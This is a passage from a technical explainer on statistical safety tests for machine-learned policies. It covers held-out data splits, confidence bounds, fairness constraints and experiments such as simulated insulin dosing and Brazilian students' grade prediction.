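Suppose that 100 developers each test one candidate policy with an error level of 5%. Eighty of the candidates are unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of passing, so on average 4 of them pass. The other 20 are safe, and each has a 50% chance of passing, so on average 10 of them pass. Of the 14 policies released, 4 are unsafe, or 29%. But only 4 of the 100 developers released an unsafe policy, which is within the 5% limit.

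The share of unsafe policies among those released depends on how good the searches were and how much data the developers held out. If larger held-out sets let safe candidates pass 90% of the time, 4 of 22 released policies would be unsafe, or 18%. If better searches made 80 of the 100 candidates safe, with the original pass rates, 1 of 41 released policies would be unsafe. A developer cannot calculate this share from one test result, because it depends on how many similar candidates are unsafe before testing.

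Among runs that pass, the measured harm rate is also biased downward, because runs in which bad luck made the policy look worse than it is are more likely to fail. The table shows this bias for a policy with a true harm rate of 10%, tested on 200 held-out cases against different limits. It uses the normal approximation with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and the policy passes when its measured rate is at least 3.5 points below the limit.

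| Limit on the harm rate | Chance of passing | Average measured rate when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| just under 10% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 13.5% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 17% | 95% | 9.8% |

In the middle row, the measured rate averages 8.3% when the policy passes and 11.7% when it fails. The average over both is the true 10%, as expected from the proof, but a developer who publishes after a pass will report 8.3% on average. A policy well under its limit passes nearly every time, so its estimate is almost right. The error is largest in the top row, where the policy is just over its limit. When such a policy passes, its reported harm rate is on average 4.4 points too low, a larger error than the 4.0 points from picking the best of twenty policies on the selection data.

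Even so, the chance of releasing an unsafe policy stays at most δ. The held-out estimate is good evidence for deciding whether to accept a policy, but it is a poor forecast of how much harm an accepted policy will do.

One remedy is to report every run, including the refusals. Readers who see all 100 results can average over passes and failures, so the errors cancel. They can also bound the expected number of unsafe releases, which they couldn't do from the successes alone. With δ = 0.05, 100 runs release at most 5 unsafe policies on average, so if 14 policies passed, roughly a third of them could be unsafe.

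The other remedy is a third sample, D3, which the developer uses only to measure a policy that has already passed. The same proof applies with D1 and D2 together in place of D1, because passing was one more step in choosing the policy and D3 played no part in that choice. This remedy requires more data. D3 must also not become another test that policies have to pass, because if the developer withdraws those that do badly on it, the estimates for the remaining ones are too optimistic again. Statisticians have also developed corrections that account for how a policy was chosen and need no extra sample. Bastani and colleagues note that these use data more efficiently but have to be tailored to the particular selection method.

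### Why cross-validation is a different test

Cross-validation also keeps training and test cases apart, and many developers treat it as a held-out test that wastes less data. In the ten-fold version, the developer divides the data into ten parts, trains a policy on nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The estimate is the average of the ten results. Li and Imai call this method more efficient than a single split because it uses every case for both training and testing.

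The estimate, however, does not describe any single policy. The ten policies were each trained on slightly different data, and the developer usually trains an eleventh on all the data and deploys it. Li and Imai prove that the cross-validated estimate is unbiased for the average performance of the rules that the algorithm would produce from random training sets of that size. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, likewise warns that the cross-validated error is not necessarily that of the model in hand. *On Estimation and Cross-validation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2021), a study of treatment rules for intensive care, similarly interprets its cross-validated death rate as the rate to expect from applying the whole procedure for choosing a rule to new data, which may not be the death rate under any one rule.

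The difference can be serious for safety. A training procedure might usually produce a policy with a harm rate of 5% but, for one data set in ten, produce one with a harm rate of 55%. Cross-validation estimates the procedure's average harm rate, which is 10%. A hospital that uses the procedure gets a single policy, whose harm rate is either 5% or 55%. Testing that policy on two hundred held-out cases would almost certainly show which.

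Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a version of this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. For a given set of inputs, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. Cross-validation on a second data set with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes would therefore estimate that true error just as well. The result matters most when a model has many parameters for the amount of data. With few parameters and a very large sample, models fitted to different samples are nearly the same, so their average error is close to the error of any one of them.

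Cross-validation also makes it harder to measure the estimate's precision. Each case is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds are correlated, and the usual formula does not account for this. Bates and colleagues simulated a classifier with 90 cases and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that comes much closer to that rate. A single split avoids the problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) notes that the ordinary methods for a fixed rule then apply.

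Cross-validation suits the search on D1, where the developer wants to know which training method tends to produce good policies, but the safety test must evaluate the specific policy that will be deployed. For the same reason, a developer should not retrain on all the data after a pass, although the extra data would probably improve the policy. The retrained policy would be a new, untested one, and D2 could not provide an unbiased test of it because it was trained partly on D2.

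## From a held-out estimate to a pass or a refusal

A developer needs a margin between a policy's estimated harm rate and the limit, even when the estimate is unbiased. If the developer accepted every policy whose measured harm rate was below the limit, a policy just over the limit would pass about half the time. A larger sample would not change this, because an unbiased estimate falls below the true value about as often as above it. Suppose the limit is 7% and a frozen policy harms 60 people in 1,000 held-out cases. The measured rate is 6%, but a policy with a true harm rate just over 7% would harm 60 people or fewer in about 12% of such samples.

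### The safety test and its proof

The margin comes from an upper confidence bound U, which the developer computes from D2. For any fixed policy θ, the bound has to satisfy

Pr(g(θ) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ.

The safety test accepts the candidate if U ≤ 0 and otherwise returns No Solution Found. When g is a harm rate minus a limit, the candidate passes if the upper bound on the harm rate does not exceed the limit.

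The proof that an unsafe policy gets through with probability at most δ has three steps:

1. Suppose the procedure returns an unsafe policy θ̂. Then g(θ̂) > 0 because the policy is unsafe, and U ≤ 0 because it passed. Hence g(θ̂) > U, so the confidence bound was wrong for this policy.
2. As in the proof that the held-out estimate is unbiased, fix D1 and with it the candidate θ̂. The bound is then wrong with probability at most δ: Pr(g(θ̂) > U | D1) ≤ δ.
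3. This holds for every possible D1, so the overall probability of returning an unsafe policy is at most δ.

*Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, a technical appendix on an algorithm called RobinHood, proves its guarantee by the same chain of events.

The actual error rate is often far below δ, because only candidates just over the limit pass with a probability close to δ. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 7%, a policy that harms 10% of people has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the exact test described below.

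A developer may want to test several properties of the same candidate. The code in UMass' *Safety Test*, a programming tutorial, computes one bound for each property and accepts the candidate only if every bound is zero or less. This needs no correction for the number of properties. A candidate that violates a property can pass only if the bound for that property is wrong, so the chance of returning a policy that violates any of them is at most the largest of the error levels. However, testing more properties leads to more refusals. If a safe policy has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 35% of the time.

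### Four confidence bounds

**Hoeffding's inequality** requires independent scores that lie within a known range of width b. It says that the mean of n scores falls short of the true value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound

U = ĝ + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For a harm rate, each case scores 1 or 0 before the limit is subtracted, so b = 1. With 60 harms in 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and the upper bound on the harm rate is 9.9%. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any distribution within the range. The margin is wide because it has to cover the worst case, in which half the scores lie at each end of the range, while scores for a harm that affects 6% of people vary much less.

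**Student's t** uses the variation in the sample:

U = ĝ + t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ · s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ is a constant from the t distribution, about 1.65 for large samples and δ = 0.05. For the same 60 harms the bound is 7.2%, the same as under the normal approximation. The formula assumes that the mean of the scores is normally distributed. For most populations this becomes nearly true as the sample grows, but it is rarely exactly true, so the error rate can exceed δ.

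**The bootstrap** estimates the distribution of the mean by drawing new samples from the held-out data. The developer draws n cases at random, with replacement, computes their mean, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The simplest version takes the 95th percentile of these means as the upper bound when δ = 0.05. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues used a refined version called BCa, for "bias-corrected and accelerated", which changes the percentile to

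Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) ).

Here Φ is the normal distribution function and z is its 1 − δ quantile, or 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled means that lie below the original mean. The constant a measures skewness, and the developer finds it by leaving out one case at a time and seeing how the mean changes. The bootstrap requires the sample to resemble the population, but it does not require the sample mean to be normally distributed. Its error rate can also exceed δ.

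**The exact binomial bound**, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, applies when each case either shows the harm or doesn't. If k of n independent cases show it, the upper bound on the harm rate is the value p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with i running from 0 to k.

At this rate, k or fewer harms would occur with probability exactly δ, and at any higher rate that probability would be lower. The bound for 60 harms in 1,000 is 7.4%. It is slightly higher than the t bound, but its guarantee holds for every sample size and every harm rate.

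The table compares three of the bounds on 1,000 cases with a limit of 7% and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Upper bound for 60 harms | Most harms that still pass | Chance that a policy with a 5% harm rate passes | Chance that a policy just over 7% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 9.9% | 31 | 0.2% | under 0.0001% |
| Exact binomial | 7.4% | 56 | 83% | 4.4% |
| Student's t | 7.2% | 57 | 86% | 5.8% |

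The policy with 60 harms fails all three tests. Nearly every policy with a true harm rate of 5% would also fail the test based on Hoeffding's bound, although such policies are safe. The t bound allows one more harm than the exact bound, which is enough to push its error rate above 5%. There is little reason to use anything but the exact bound when harm is a yes-or-no outcome.

The developer has to choose which bound to use before looking at the results. With 60 harms and a limit of 7.3%, the policy passes under the t bound but not under the exact bound, so a developer who computed both and kept the lower one would be selecting a favourable result again.

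Choosing a bound is harder for scores that measure severity, because the exact binomial bound is not available. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its guarantee relies on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that the sample mean is normally distributed. They defend these algorithms by arguing that bounds without such assumptions often need an impractical amount of data, and that medical researchers commonly use t-tests and the bootstrap. They concede that users may not know which assumptions an algorithm makes, and ask designers to state them. In their 2015 paper, they say that if conditions change after the data is collected and before the policy is used, the error from assuming a normally distributed mean may be the smaller problem.

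### Harms that do not appear in the sample

The bounds differ most when the held-out cases contain no harm at all. If none of 1,000 cases shows harm, Hoeffding's bound on the harm rate is 3.9%, but the t bound is zero because every score is the same and so s = 0. The bootstrap bound is also zero because every bootstrap sample is harmless. A developer who used either the t bound or the bootstrap would pass the policy under any limit.

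The exact bound has a simple form in this case. A policy with harm rate p shows no harm in n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which is 0.30% for 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05. A convenient approximation is 3/n, known as the rule of three.

The same formula gives the number of cases needed to certify that a harm is rare. To show at δ = 0.05 that a harm rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs n harm-free cases with 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 2,995. At δ = 0.01, n must be at least 4,603. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million harm-free cases at δ = 0.05, because its margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

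These are the smallest samples with which any policy could pass, and a safe policy may still fail. A policy with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of causing no harm in 2,995 cases. One with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 74% of the time. To allow one harm, a developer needs about 4,740 cases. With 10,000 cases, a policy can pass with up to four harms, so the policy with a rate of 1 in 2,000 passes 44% of the time and the one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes more than 99% of the time.

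The developer also has to fix the number of cases in advance. A developer who plans for 2,995 cases, sees one harm and then decides to collect 1,745 more has given the policy a second chance to pass, which the calculation does not account for.

Rare, very severe harms are even harder to rule out. Suppose one case in 10,000 has a severity of 1,000 and all the others have a severity of zero. The true mean is 0.1, but 90% of the time a held-out sample of 1,000 cases includes no severe case, and the t and bootstrap bounds are then zero. Hoeffding's inequality allows for unseen severe cases, because b is 1,000, but its margin of 38.7 is too wide to be useful. A developer can instead count such events as a separate yes-or-no harm with its own limit.

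### How the bounds behave on skewed data

In their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues compared three bounds in a simulation. They drew samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. They chose it because testing a policy on another policy's records produces estimates with a similar tail. For sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, they computed a 95% lower bound on the mean and counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean, over 100,000 trials.

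A correct 95% bound should be wrong in at most 5% of trials. The first method was a concentration inequality that Thomas and colleagues had designed for data with long tails. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it makes no assumption of normality. It was never wrong, so it was much more cautious than necessary. The t bound's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The BCa bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% at every sample size.

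These results are for lower bounds, which the 2015 paper used to test whether a policy's performance was high enough. A test for harm needs an upper bound, and skewness has the opposite effect on an upper t bound. When a sample happens to contain few values from the long tail, its mean and standard deviation are both too low, and so is the upper bound. A standard first-order correction for skewness suggests that, for the same gamma distribution, a 95% upper t bound would be wrong about 8% of the time with 20 cases and 6% with 200.

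Rare yes-or-no harms are more skewed than this. If a policy harms 1% of people, a sample of 200 held-out cases will contain no harm 13% of the time. The t bound is then zero, so its error rate is 13% instead of the intended 5%. A developer testing for a rare harm should therefore not rely on the finding that the t bound is cautious on small samples.

### Fairness measures

Many fairness properties limit the absolute gap between two groups' rates. Unlike an estimated harm rate, an estimate of this gap is biased upward even on fresh data. Suppose a policy makes errors for 20% of people in each of two groups, and the developer tests it on 100 people from each. One sample might show error rates of 17% and 22%, and another might show the reverse, but the absolute gap is 5 points in both. Over many samples, the absolute gap averages 4.5 points, even though the true gap is zero and the signed differences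 average to zero.

The bias shrinks as the groups get larger. With 10,000 people in each, the average gap would be 0.45 points. A policy that treats everyone equally well will therefore tend to show a larger gap for a small minority than for a large one.

One solution is to bound the signed difference in both directions. To test the gap in mean prediction errors, Thomas and colleagues pair the first applicant in one group with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. The difference between the two errors in a pair is an unbiased estimate of the signed gap d. They compute an upper bound on d and another on −d, and the larger of the two is an upper bound on |d|. They give each bound an error level of δ/2, but δ would be enough for each, because the true gap can exceed the tolerance in only one direction. Pairing discards the surplus members of the larger group.

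They tried this on the artificial job applicants described in the first section, with a tolerance of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 2,000 trials for each amount of data. With the t bound, the algorithm needed about 1,500 applicants before it returned a policy more often than not. With Hoeffding's inequality it needed about 500,000. Its error rate stayed below 5% with the t bound, and with Hoeffding's inequality it never returned an unfair policy. (Strictly, the second guarantee was approximate too, because normally distributed aptitudes have no finite range.)

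The other solution is to bound each group's rate separately and then combine the bounds. *Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions* does this with interval arithmetic. If one group's rate lies between l₁ and u₁ and the other's between l₂ and u₂, then their difference lies between l₁ − u₂ and u₁ − l₂. The upper bound on the absolute gap is the larger of u₁ − l₂ and u₂ − l₁. Similar rules cover sums, products, ratios and maxima, so a user can write almost any formula for unfairness and a program can compute a bound on it. *Constructing Constraint Objectives* applies the method to a bank's loan decisions, and *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, uses a loan example for demographic parity.

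| Fairness definition | What should be equal across groups | Applicants who count |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share approved | Everyone in the group |
| Predictive equality | Share approved among those who would not repay | Only those who would not repay |
| Equal opportunity | Share refused among those who would repay | Only those who would repay |
| Equalized odds | Both of the preceding shares | Everyone, split by repayment |
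| Treatment equality | Ratio of wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals | Everyone who received a wrong decision |

(The appendix's printed formula for equalized odds compares one group's wrongful approvals with the other group's correct ones. A perfect policy would then have a gap of 2, so this must be a slip.)

Separate bounds are flexible but require more data. Suppose each of the two groups of 100 shows 20 errors. With the normal approximation and a 2.5% chance of error at each end, each group's rate lies between 12.2% and 27.8%. The upper bound on the gap is then 15.7 points, although the measured gap is zero. Bounding the signed difference directly gives 9.3 points, because sampling errors in the two groups rarely both go the wrong way by the full margin. Certifying a gap of at most 5 points when the measured gap is zero takes about 980 people in each group with separate bounds and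 about 350 with the direct bound.

Ratios need even more data. In an example from UMass Amherst, neither group's false negative rate may be more than 1.1 times the other's. If both measured rates are 20%, certifying this with a separate bound on each rate takes about 6,800 relevant people in each group. If the lower bound on the denominator reaches zero, the ratio has no finite upper bound and the test must refuse.

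Small groups contribute most of the uncertainty. Suppose a sample of 10,000 people contains 9,500 from a majority and 500 from a minority, both with an error rate of 20%. The margins are 0.8 points for the majority and 3.5 for the minority, which add up to 4.3. Another 9,500 people from the majority would lower the total by only 0.2 points, while another 500 from the minority would lower it by 1.0. The developer should therefore plan the held-out sample around the smallest group in the formula. For equal opportunity, that group may be the minority members who would repay a loan, and there can be far fewer of them than in the minority as a whole.

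Hoag and colleagues turned the method into software that accepts such formulas. In their demonstration, a program predicted house prices from invented data and had to be similarly accurate in two postal districts. It returned a policy only once it had about 1,000 data points. None of the policies it returned violated the requirement, whereas ordinary linear regression always did.

### Predicting students' grades

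The best-known test on real data used the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exams. The safety requirement was that the mean prediction errors for men and women differ by at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05. Their algorithm fitted a linear rule on a fifth of the data it received and tested the rule on the rest with the t bound, so the 95% guarantee was approximate.

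The experiment used leave-one-out cross-validation. Each of the algorithm's 43,303 runs left out one student and predicted that student's grade. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28. The algorithm with the safety test had a gap of 0.03, and its predictions were slightly less accurate. It returned a policy in every run.

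That count cannot show how often the algorithm would fail on fresh data from the same population, because any two runs shared all but one of their students. The absence of refusals is also unsurprising, since each run held out about 34,600 students. The experiment does show that the tolerance could be met on real records with a small loss of accuracy.

Thomas and colleagues also penalized the gap during training without a safety test. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap was still 0.26, and with a weight of 1.0, it fell to 0.04. When they added the safety test and a search designed to pass it, the gap was 0.03 even with a weight of 0.1, so a badly chosen penalty weight did less harm.

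*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* used the same records to predict whether a student's average grade would exceed 3.0. It tested five fairness definitions, with 250 trials for various amounts of data and δ = 0.05. The algorithms with a safety test kept violations within the accepted rate for all five definitions. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition. These repeated trials are more informative about the error rate than the leave-one-out runs.

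### Simulated insulin dosing

The second well-known experiment concerned a person with type 1 diabetes who injects insulin before meals. The dose follows a standard formula:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + meal size / CR,

where CF and CR are two settings that a doctor chooses for each patient. If CR is too small, the doses are too large and blood sugar can fall dangerously low. Thomas and colleagues used one simulated adult from a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials before clinical testing. The patient ate three meals a day, of random size and at random times.

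The doctor's initial policy drew a new pair of settings each day, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. This range included nearly ideal settings and others that often caused low blood sugar. The algorithm could replace this range with one of 27 narrower ones, each covering a quarter of the original. The safety property was the increase in a penalty for low blood sugar compared with the doctor's policy, and δ was 0.05.

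Because this version of the experiment had only 27 candidates, the algorithm tested all of them on the same data instead of using a held-out split. It used t bounds and divided δ by 28 to account for the 27 candidates and the doctor's policy. It estimated each candidate's results by reweighting the recorded days, then returned the passing candidate with the best predicted control of blood sugar. If none passed, the doctor's policy stayed in use.

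Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data. The algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after only one month, did so frequently after 100 to 150 days, and almost always after six months. It never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A similar algorithm without the safety requirement always returned a new policy, and with little data that policy often made low blood sugar more common, even though the algorithm's objective penalized low blood sugar. After about 75 days, at least 95% of the policies from this second algorithm were safe, so the safety guarantee delayed new policies by roughly 25 to 75 days.

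The algorithm returned no unsafe policy in 200 independent trials, so by the exact binomial bound, its error rate with that amount of data is below 1.5% with 95% confidence, well within the accepted 5%. The result applies to this simulated patient and to the version of the algorithm that used an approximate model of the patient to reduce the noise in its estimates. Without that model, the algorithm sometimes returned unsafe policies, though in well under 5% of trials.

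*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* reported the insulin application again in 2019, also with 200 trials and no unsafe policy. In that report, the algorithm found improvements with one to five months of data. The article presents the experiment as a proof of principle and does not recommend the learned policies for patients.

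## Choosing a policy that can pass, and deciding how much data to hold out

A procedure with a safety test can fail by returning an unsafe policy or by rejecting a safe one. It is valid if it returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. Its power is the probability that it returns a new policy when a safe and useful one is available. The safety test alone ensures validity, but power also depends on the search, because a policy can pass the test only if the search finds it first.

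Suppose again that the limit on the harm rate is 7%, δ is 0.05 and the developer holds out 1,000 cases, so that the exact binomial test passes a policy with up to 56 harms. A policy with a true harm rate of 6% is safe but passes only about a third of the time, while one with a rate of 4% passes 99% of the time. If the policy with the 6% rate is slightly more effective, a search that ignores the test will select it, and the developer will usually get No Solution Found.

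### A search that predicts the test

The search needs the number of held-out cases, m, to predict from D1 whether a policy will pass. The developer has already fixed m, and it contains no information about the cases themselves. The code in the UMass tutorial gives m to the search.

With the t bound, the predicted upper bound on g is

Û = ĝ₁ + t₁₋δ,ₘ₋₁ · s₁/√m,

where ĝ₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's scores on D1. Suppose D1 has 250 cases and D2 has 1,000. A policy that harms 15 people in D1 has a measured harm rate of 6% and a predicted bound of 7.2%, so the search expects it to fail. With 14 harms the predicted bound is 6.8%, and the search expects it to pass. If the search put its own 250 cases into the formula instead of m, it would expect any policy with more than 11 harms to fail, and would pass over safe policies that the real test would often accept.

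Thomas and colleagues built their 2015 search around a prediction of this kind. Because their test compared a lower bound on performance with a baseline b, the search gave each policy the score

- f̂(θ), its predicted performance, if its predicted lower bound was at least b;
- the predicted lower bound itself otherwise.

The search puts forward the policy with the highest score. If some policies are expected to pass, this is the best performer among them. If none is, it is the policy expected to come closest to passing, which in a test of harm is the one with the lowest predicted upper bound. An ordinary learning algorithm could supply the candidate instead, with the same guarantee, but its candidates might fail more often.

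### Why the prediction is too optimistic

The winner's curse affects the predicted bound too. Suppose twenty policies all have a true harm rate of 7%, exactly at the limit, and the developer measures each on 250 independent cases. The lowest measured rate will be about 4%, which gives a predicted bound of 5%. The policy with that rate seems certain to pass, but it has only about a 1 in 20 chance of passing on the held-out data. Thomas and colleagues describe the same failure when there are few records, where the search finds a policy that is predicted to perform exceptionally well and pass easily but then fails.

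The formula for Û makes this worse. Its margin shrinks as D2 grows, but most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller D1. In the example, the margin is about 1 percentage point, while the standard error of a measurement on D1 is 1.6 points. Even without selection bias, a policy whose predicted bound is exactly at the limit has about an even chance of passing, because the held-out estimate is as likely to be worse than predicted as better.

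One repair is to widen the predicted bound by multiplying its margin by a factor such as two. For a policy that D1 measures accurately, doubling the margin raises the chance of passing at the edge from about one half to over 90%. Chittepu and colleagues also widened the bound when they trained language models. But the right factor depends on how noisy D1 is and how many policies the search compares. For the lucky policy above, a doubled margin gives a predicted bound of 6%, which is still under the limit, and only a tripled margin would push it over. With a tripled margin, though, the search would also predict failure about four times in five for a policy with a true harm rate of 5%, which would pass the real t test 86% of the time. The search might then propose a more cautious and less useful policy instead. Widening the prediction doesn't affect validity, because the test itself stays the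 same.

Thomas and colleagues used another repair, which limits how far the new policy may move from the old one. They searched only among mixtures

α × (new policy) + (1 − α) × (old policy),

with α between 0 and 1. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture can take it with a probability from 0.2 to 0.7. A small α leaves the search little room to exploit noise, but it also rules out large improvements.

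They chose α by cross-validation inside D1, which they split into up to 20 parts. They kept the α whose policies had the highest average score on the parts left out, and then used it to search for a policy again on all of D1.

### Results on Mountain Car

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each record, or trajectory, covers one complete attempt. They used the estimated performance of the initial policy as the baseline and set δ to 0.05. They ran 100 trials for each amount of data, without the limit on distance.

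Thomas and colleagues tested their procedure with 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories. With the concentration inequality, the only one of their bounds that needs no false assumption, the procedure never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories, but it produced safe improvements with 900. Because they tested no sizes between 200 and 900, 900 is not a precise threshold. They report that cross-validating α cut the requirement to 400, but they did not publish those results. The t bound needed less data than the concentration inequality, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three led to an optimal policy.

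The reported error rates are for a different version of the algorithm, which repeats the search and test as new trajectories arrive and reuses earlier test data. On Mountain Car, it wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time with every bound tested, well below the 5% allowed. It made no errors in a small grid world or in a simulation of targeted advertising based on a company's data, although the advertising results came from only ten trials. These low rates suggest that reusing test data did little harm in these problems, but they do not show that reuse is safe in general.

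In the same experiments, cross-validation helped mainly at the start, when there were few trajectories. Thomas and colleagues stopped using it once the algorithm had found its first improvement, because continuing took much more computing time and gave little benefit.

### How to divide the data

Moving cases from D2 to D1 helps the search find a better policy and makes its predictions more accurate, but it also loosens the confidence bound, so a given safe policy is less likely to pass. If D1 has almost no cases, the search picks a policy nearly at random, and if D2 has almost none, nearly every policy fails the test.

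The best way to divide the data between D1 and D2 depends on whether finding a safe policy is harder than certifying it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 cases and ten policies, of which only one is safe under a 7% limit on the harm rate. The developer picks the policy with the lowest harm rate on D1, then tests it on D2 using the exact binomial test with δ = 0.05. The table shows the approximate chance that the safe policy is picked and passes, if the measurements on D1 are independent.

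| Share of cases in D1 | Safe policy harms 4%, the others 8% | Safe policy harms 5%, the others 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 65% |
| 20% | 75% | 70% |
| 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 60% | 80% | 45% |
| 80% | 45% | 20% |

In the middle column, the safe policy is hard to distinguish from the others but passes the test easily once found, so the search should get a larger share of the data. In the last column, the safe policy is easy to identify but close enough to the limit that the test needs most of the data.

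The one-fifth to four-fifths split of Thomas and colleagues does better in the last column, and the UMass tutorial's 40% to 60% split does better in the middle one. The tutorial calls its choice arbitrary and the best division an open question. Both splits give the test more than half the data, which suits a cautious developer, who can repeat a poor search on D1 but cannot enlarge a D2 that proves too small after the test.

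*SNPL* compared three ways of splitting data between selecting a policy and testing its safety, using artificial data with 1,000 records and 2,500 candidate policies. The procedure returned a new policy in 51% of runs when it used a quarter of the data for selection, 40% when it used half, and 21% when it used three quarters. None of the returned policies was unsafe.

A very small D2 can also undermine validity if the bound is only approximate. In the same study's text-message experiments, described below, the accepted error level δ was 10%. With 500 or fewer records, three quarters of them used for selection, as many as 44% of the returned policies broke a limit. That figure excludes refusals, so it is not directly comparable with δ, but 125 noisy records at most were clearly too few to test a policy with a bound that assumes a normal distribution.

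### Choosing policies that are easier to test

When the data are split, the policy search uses only D1 and the safety test uses only D2. This limitation matters most when effects are small compared with the noise, because a policy that looks good on one part of the data may then look bad on the other. One response is to keep the split but choose policies whose benefits can be demonstrated with D2.

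Bastani and colleagues (2025) call this inference-aware policy optimization. They consider policies that assign treatments and are tested on data from a randomized experiment. Their search weighs a policy's expected improvement against the expected z-score of that improvement on the test set. The z-score is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. A higher z-score makes a significant result more likely.

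For a single treatment, the solution is simple. Let p be the probability with which the experiment treated a person, τ the predicted effect of treatment on that person, and η the variance of that person's contribution to the estimated effect. If τ is positive, the new policy treats the person with probability

min(p + c · τ/η, 1),

and if τ is negative, it lowers the probability in the same way until it reaches zero. The constant c is the same for everyone and sets how ambitious the policy is. As c grows, the policy moves from the experiment's random assignment towards giving each person whichever option has the better predicted outcome. The highest expected z-score is √Σ(τ²/η), summed over the people in the test set, and the policy keeps it until the first person's probability reaches zero or one. After that, expected improvement keeps rising while the z-score falls.

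The 2015 search used one α to limit how far the policy could move for everyone. This method moves further from the old probabilities for people with large, predictable effects and stays close to them for people with noisy outcomes. Bastani and colleagues give an example of two people who benefit equally from treatment, but one's outcome is much less predictable. As the other person's outcome becomes nearly certain, the expected z-score of treating both never exceeds 2, while the more cautious policy's expected z-score grows without limit. They also show that adding people with noisy outcomes can lower the expected z-score of a policy that always picks the option with the better predicted outcome.

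They tried the method on an experiment that sent 22 different flu-vaccine reminders to pharmacy patients, with 474,667 patients for training and 203,429 for testing. Their model predicted that choosing the best predicted message for each patient would raise vaccinations by 20%. On the test set, the increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. One policy from the new method had a similar estimated increase that was significant at the 95% level, and another had half that increase but was significant at the 99% level.

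These policies seem to have been picked from the range of solutions for their test results, so their significance levels do not come from a test on data held out from selection. The paper warns that trying several values of c on the test data causes this problem, and gives a rule for setting c in advance from the desired improvement and z-score. In its simulations of refugee placement, no policy showed a significant gain when placement could not affect employment. When placement had a small effect, the ordinary search found no significant gain, while the new method found gains significant at up to the 99% level.

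The method assumes that the developer knows the probabilities with which the experiment assigned treatments, and it relies on a model to predict the average and variance of each person's outcomes. The search can also use the characteristics of the people in the test set, though not their treatments or outcomes. The estimate of the improvement among those people is still unbiased, but a developer who needs a guarantee for the wider population should hold out these characteristics too.

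### Selecting and testing on the same data

*SNPL* (short for "safe noisy policy learning") removes the split between selection and testing. It starts from a fixed list of policies, a goal to improve and one or more guardrails, which are outcomes that must not get worse by more than a set amount. The method has three steps:

1. For each policy, compute a confidence bound for every guardrail from all the data, and take the least favourable one. Add random noise to this bound and to the passing threshold, and shortlist the policy if its noisy bound clears the noisy threshold. Stop when the shortlist is full.
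2. Recompute the bounds for the shortlisted policies without noise, at a stricter error level, so that they all hold at once.
3. Return the policy with the best estimated goal outcome among those that pass, or keep the existing policy if none does.

The noise makes the shortlist insensitive to any one record. Replacing a single record may change the probability of any given shortlist by at most a factor of e^ε, a condition borrowed from research on privacy. Because the shortlist depends so little on the accidents of the sample, a small correction to the error level makes up for having used the same data to choose it. With n records and ε = γ/√n, the stricter level is

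δ′ = (δ − c) · exp(−γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/c)/2)),

where c is any number between zero and δ. The experiments used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, and the best choice of c then gives δ′ of about 0.08. The method also needs simultaneous bounds only for the shortlist, rather than for every policy on the original list.

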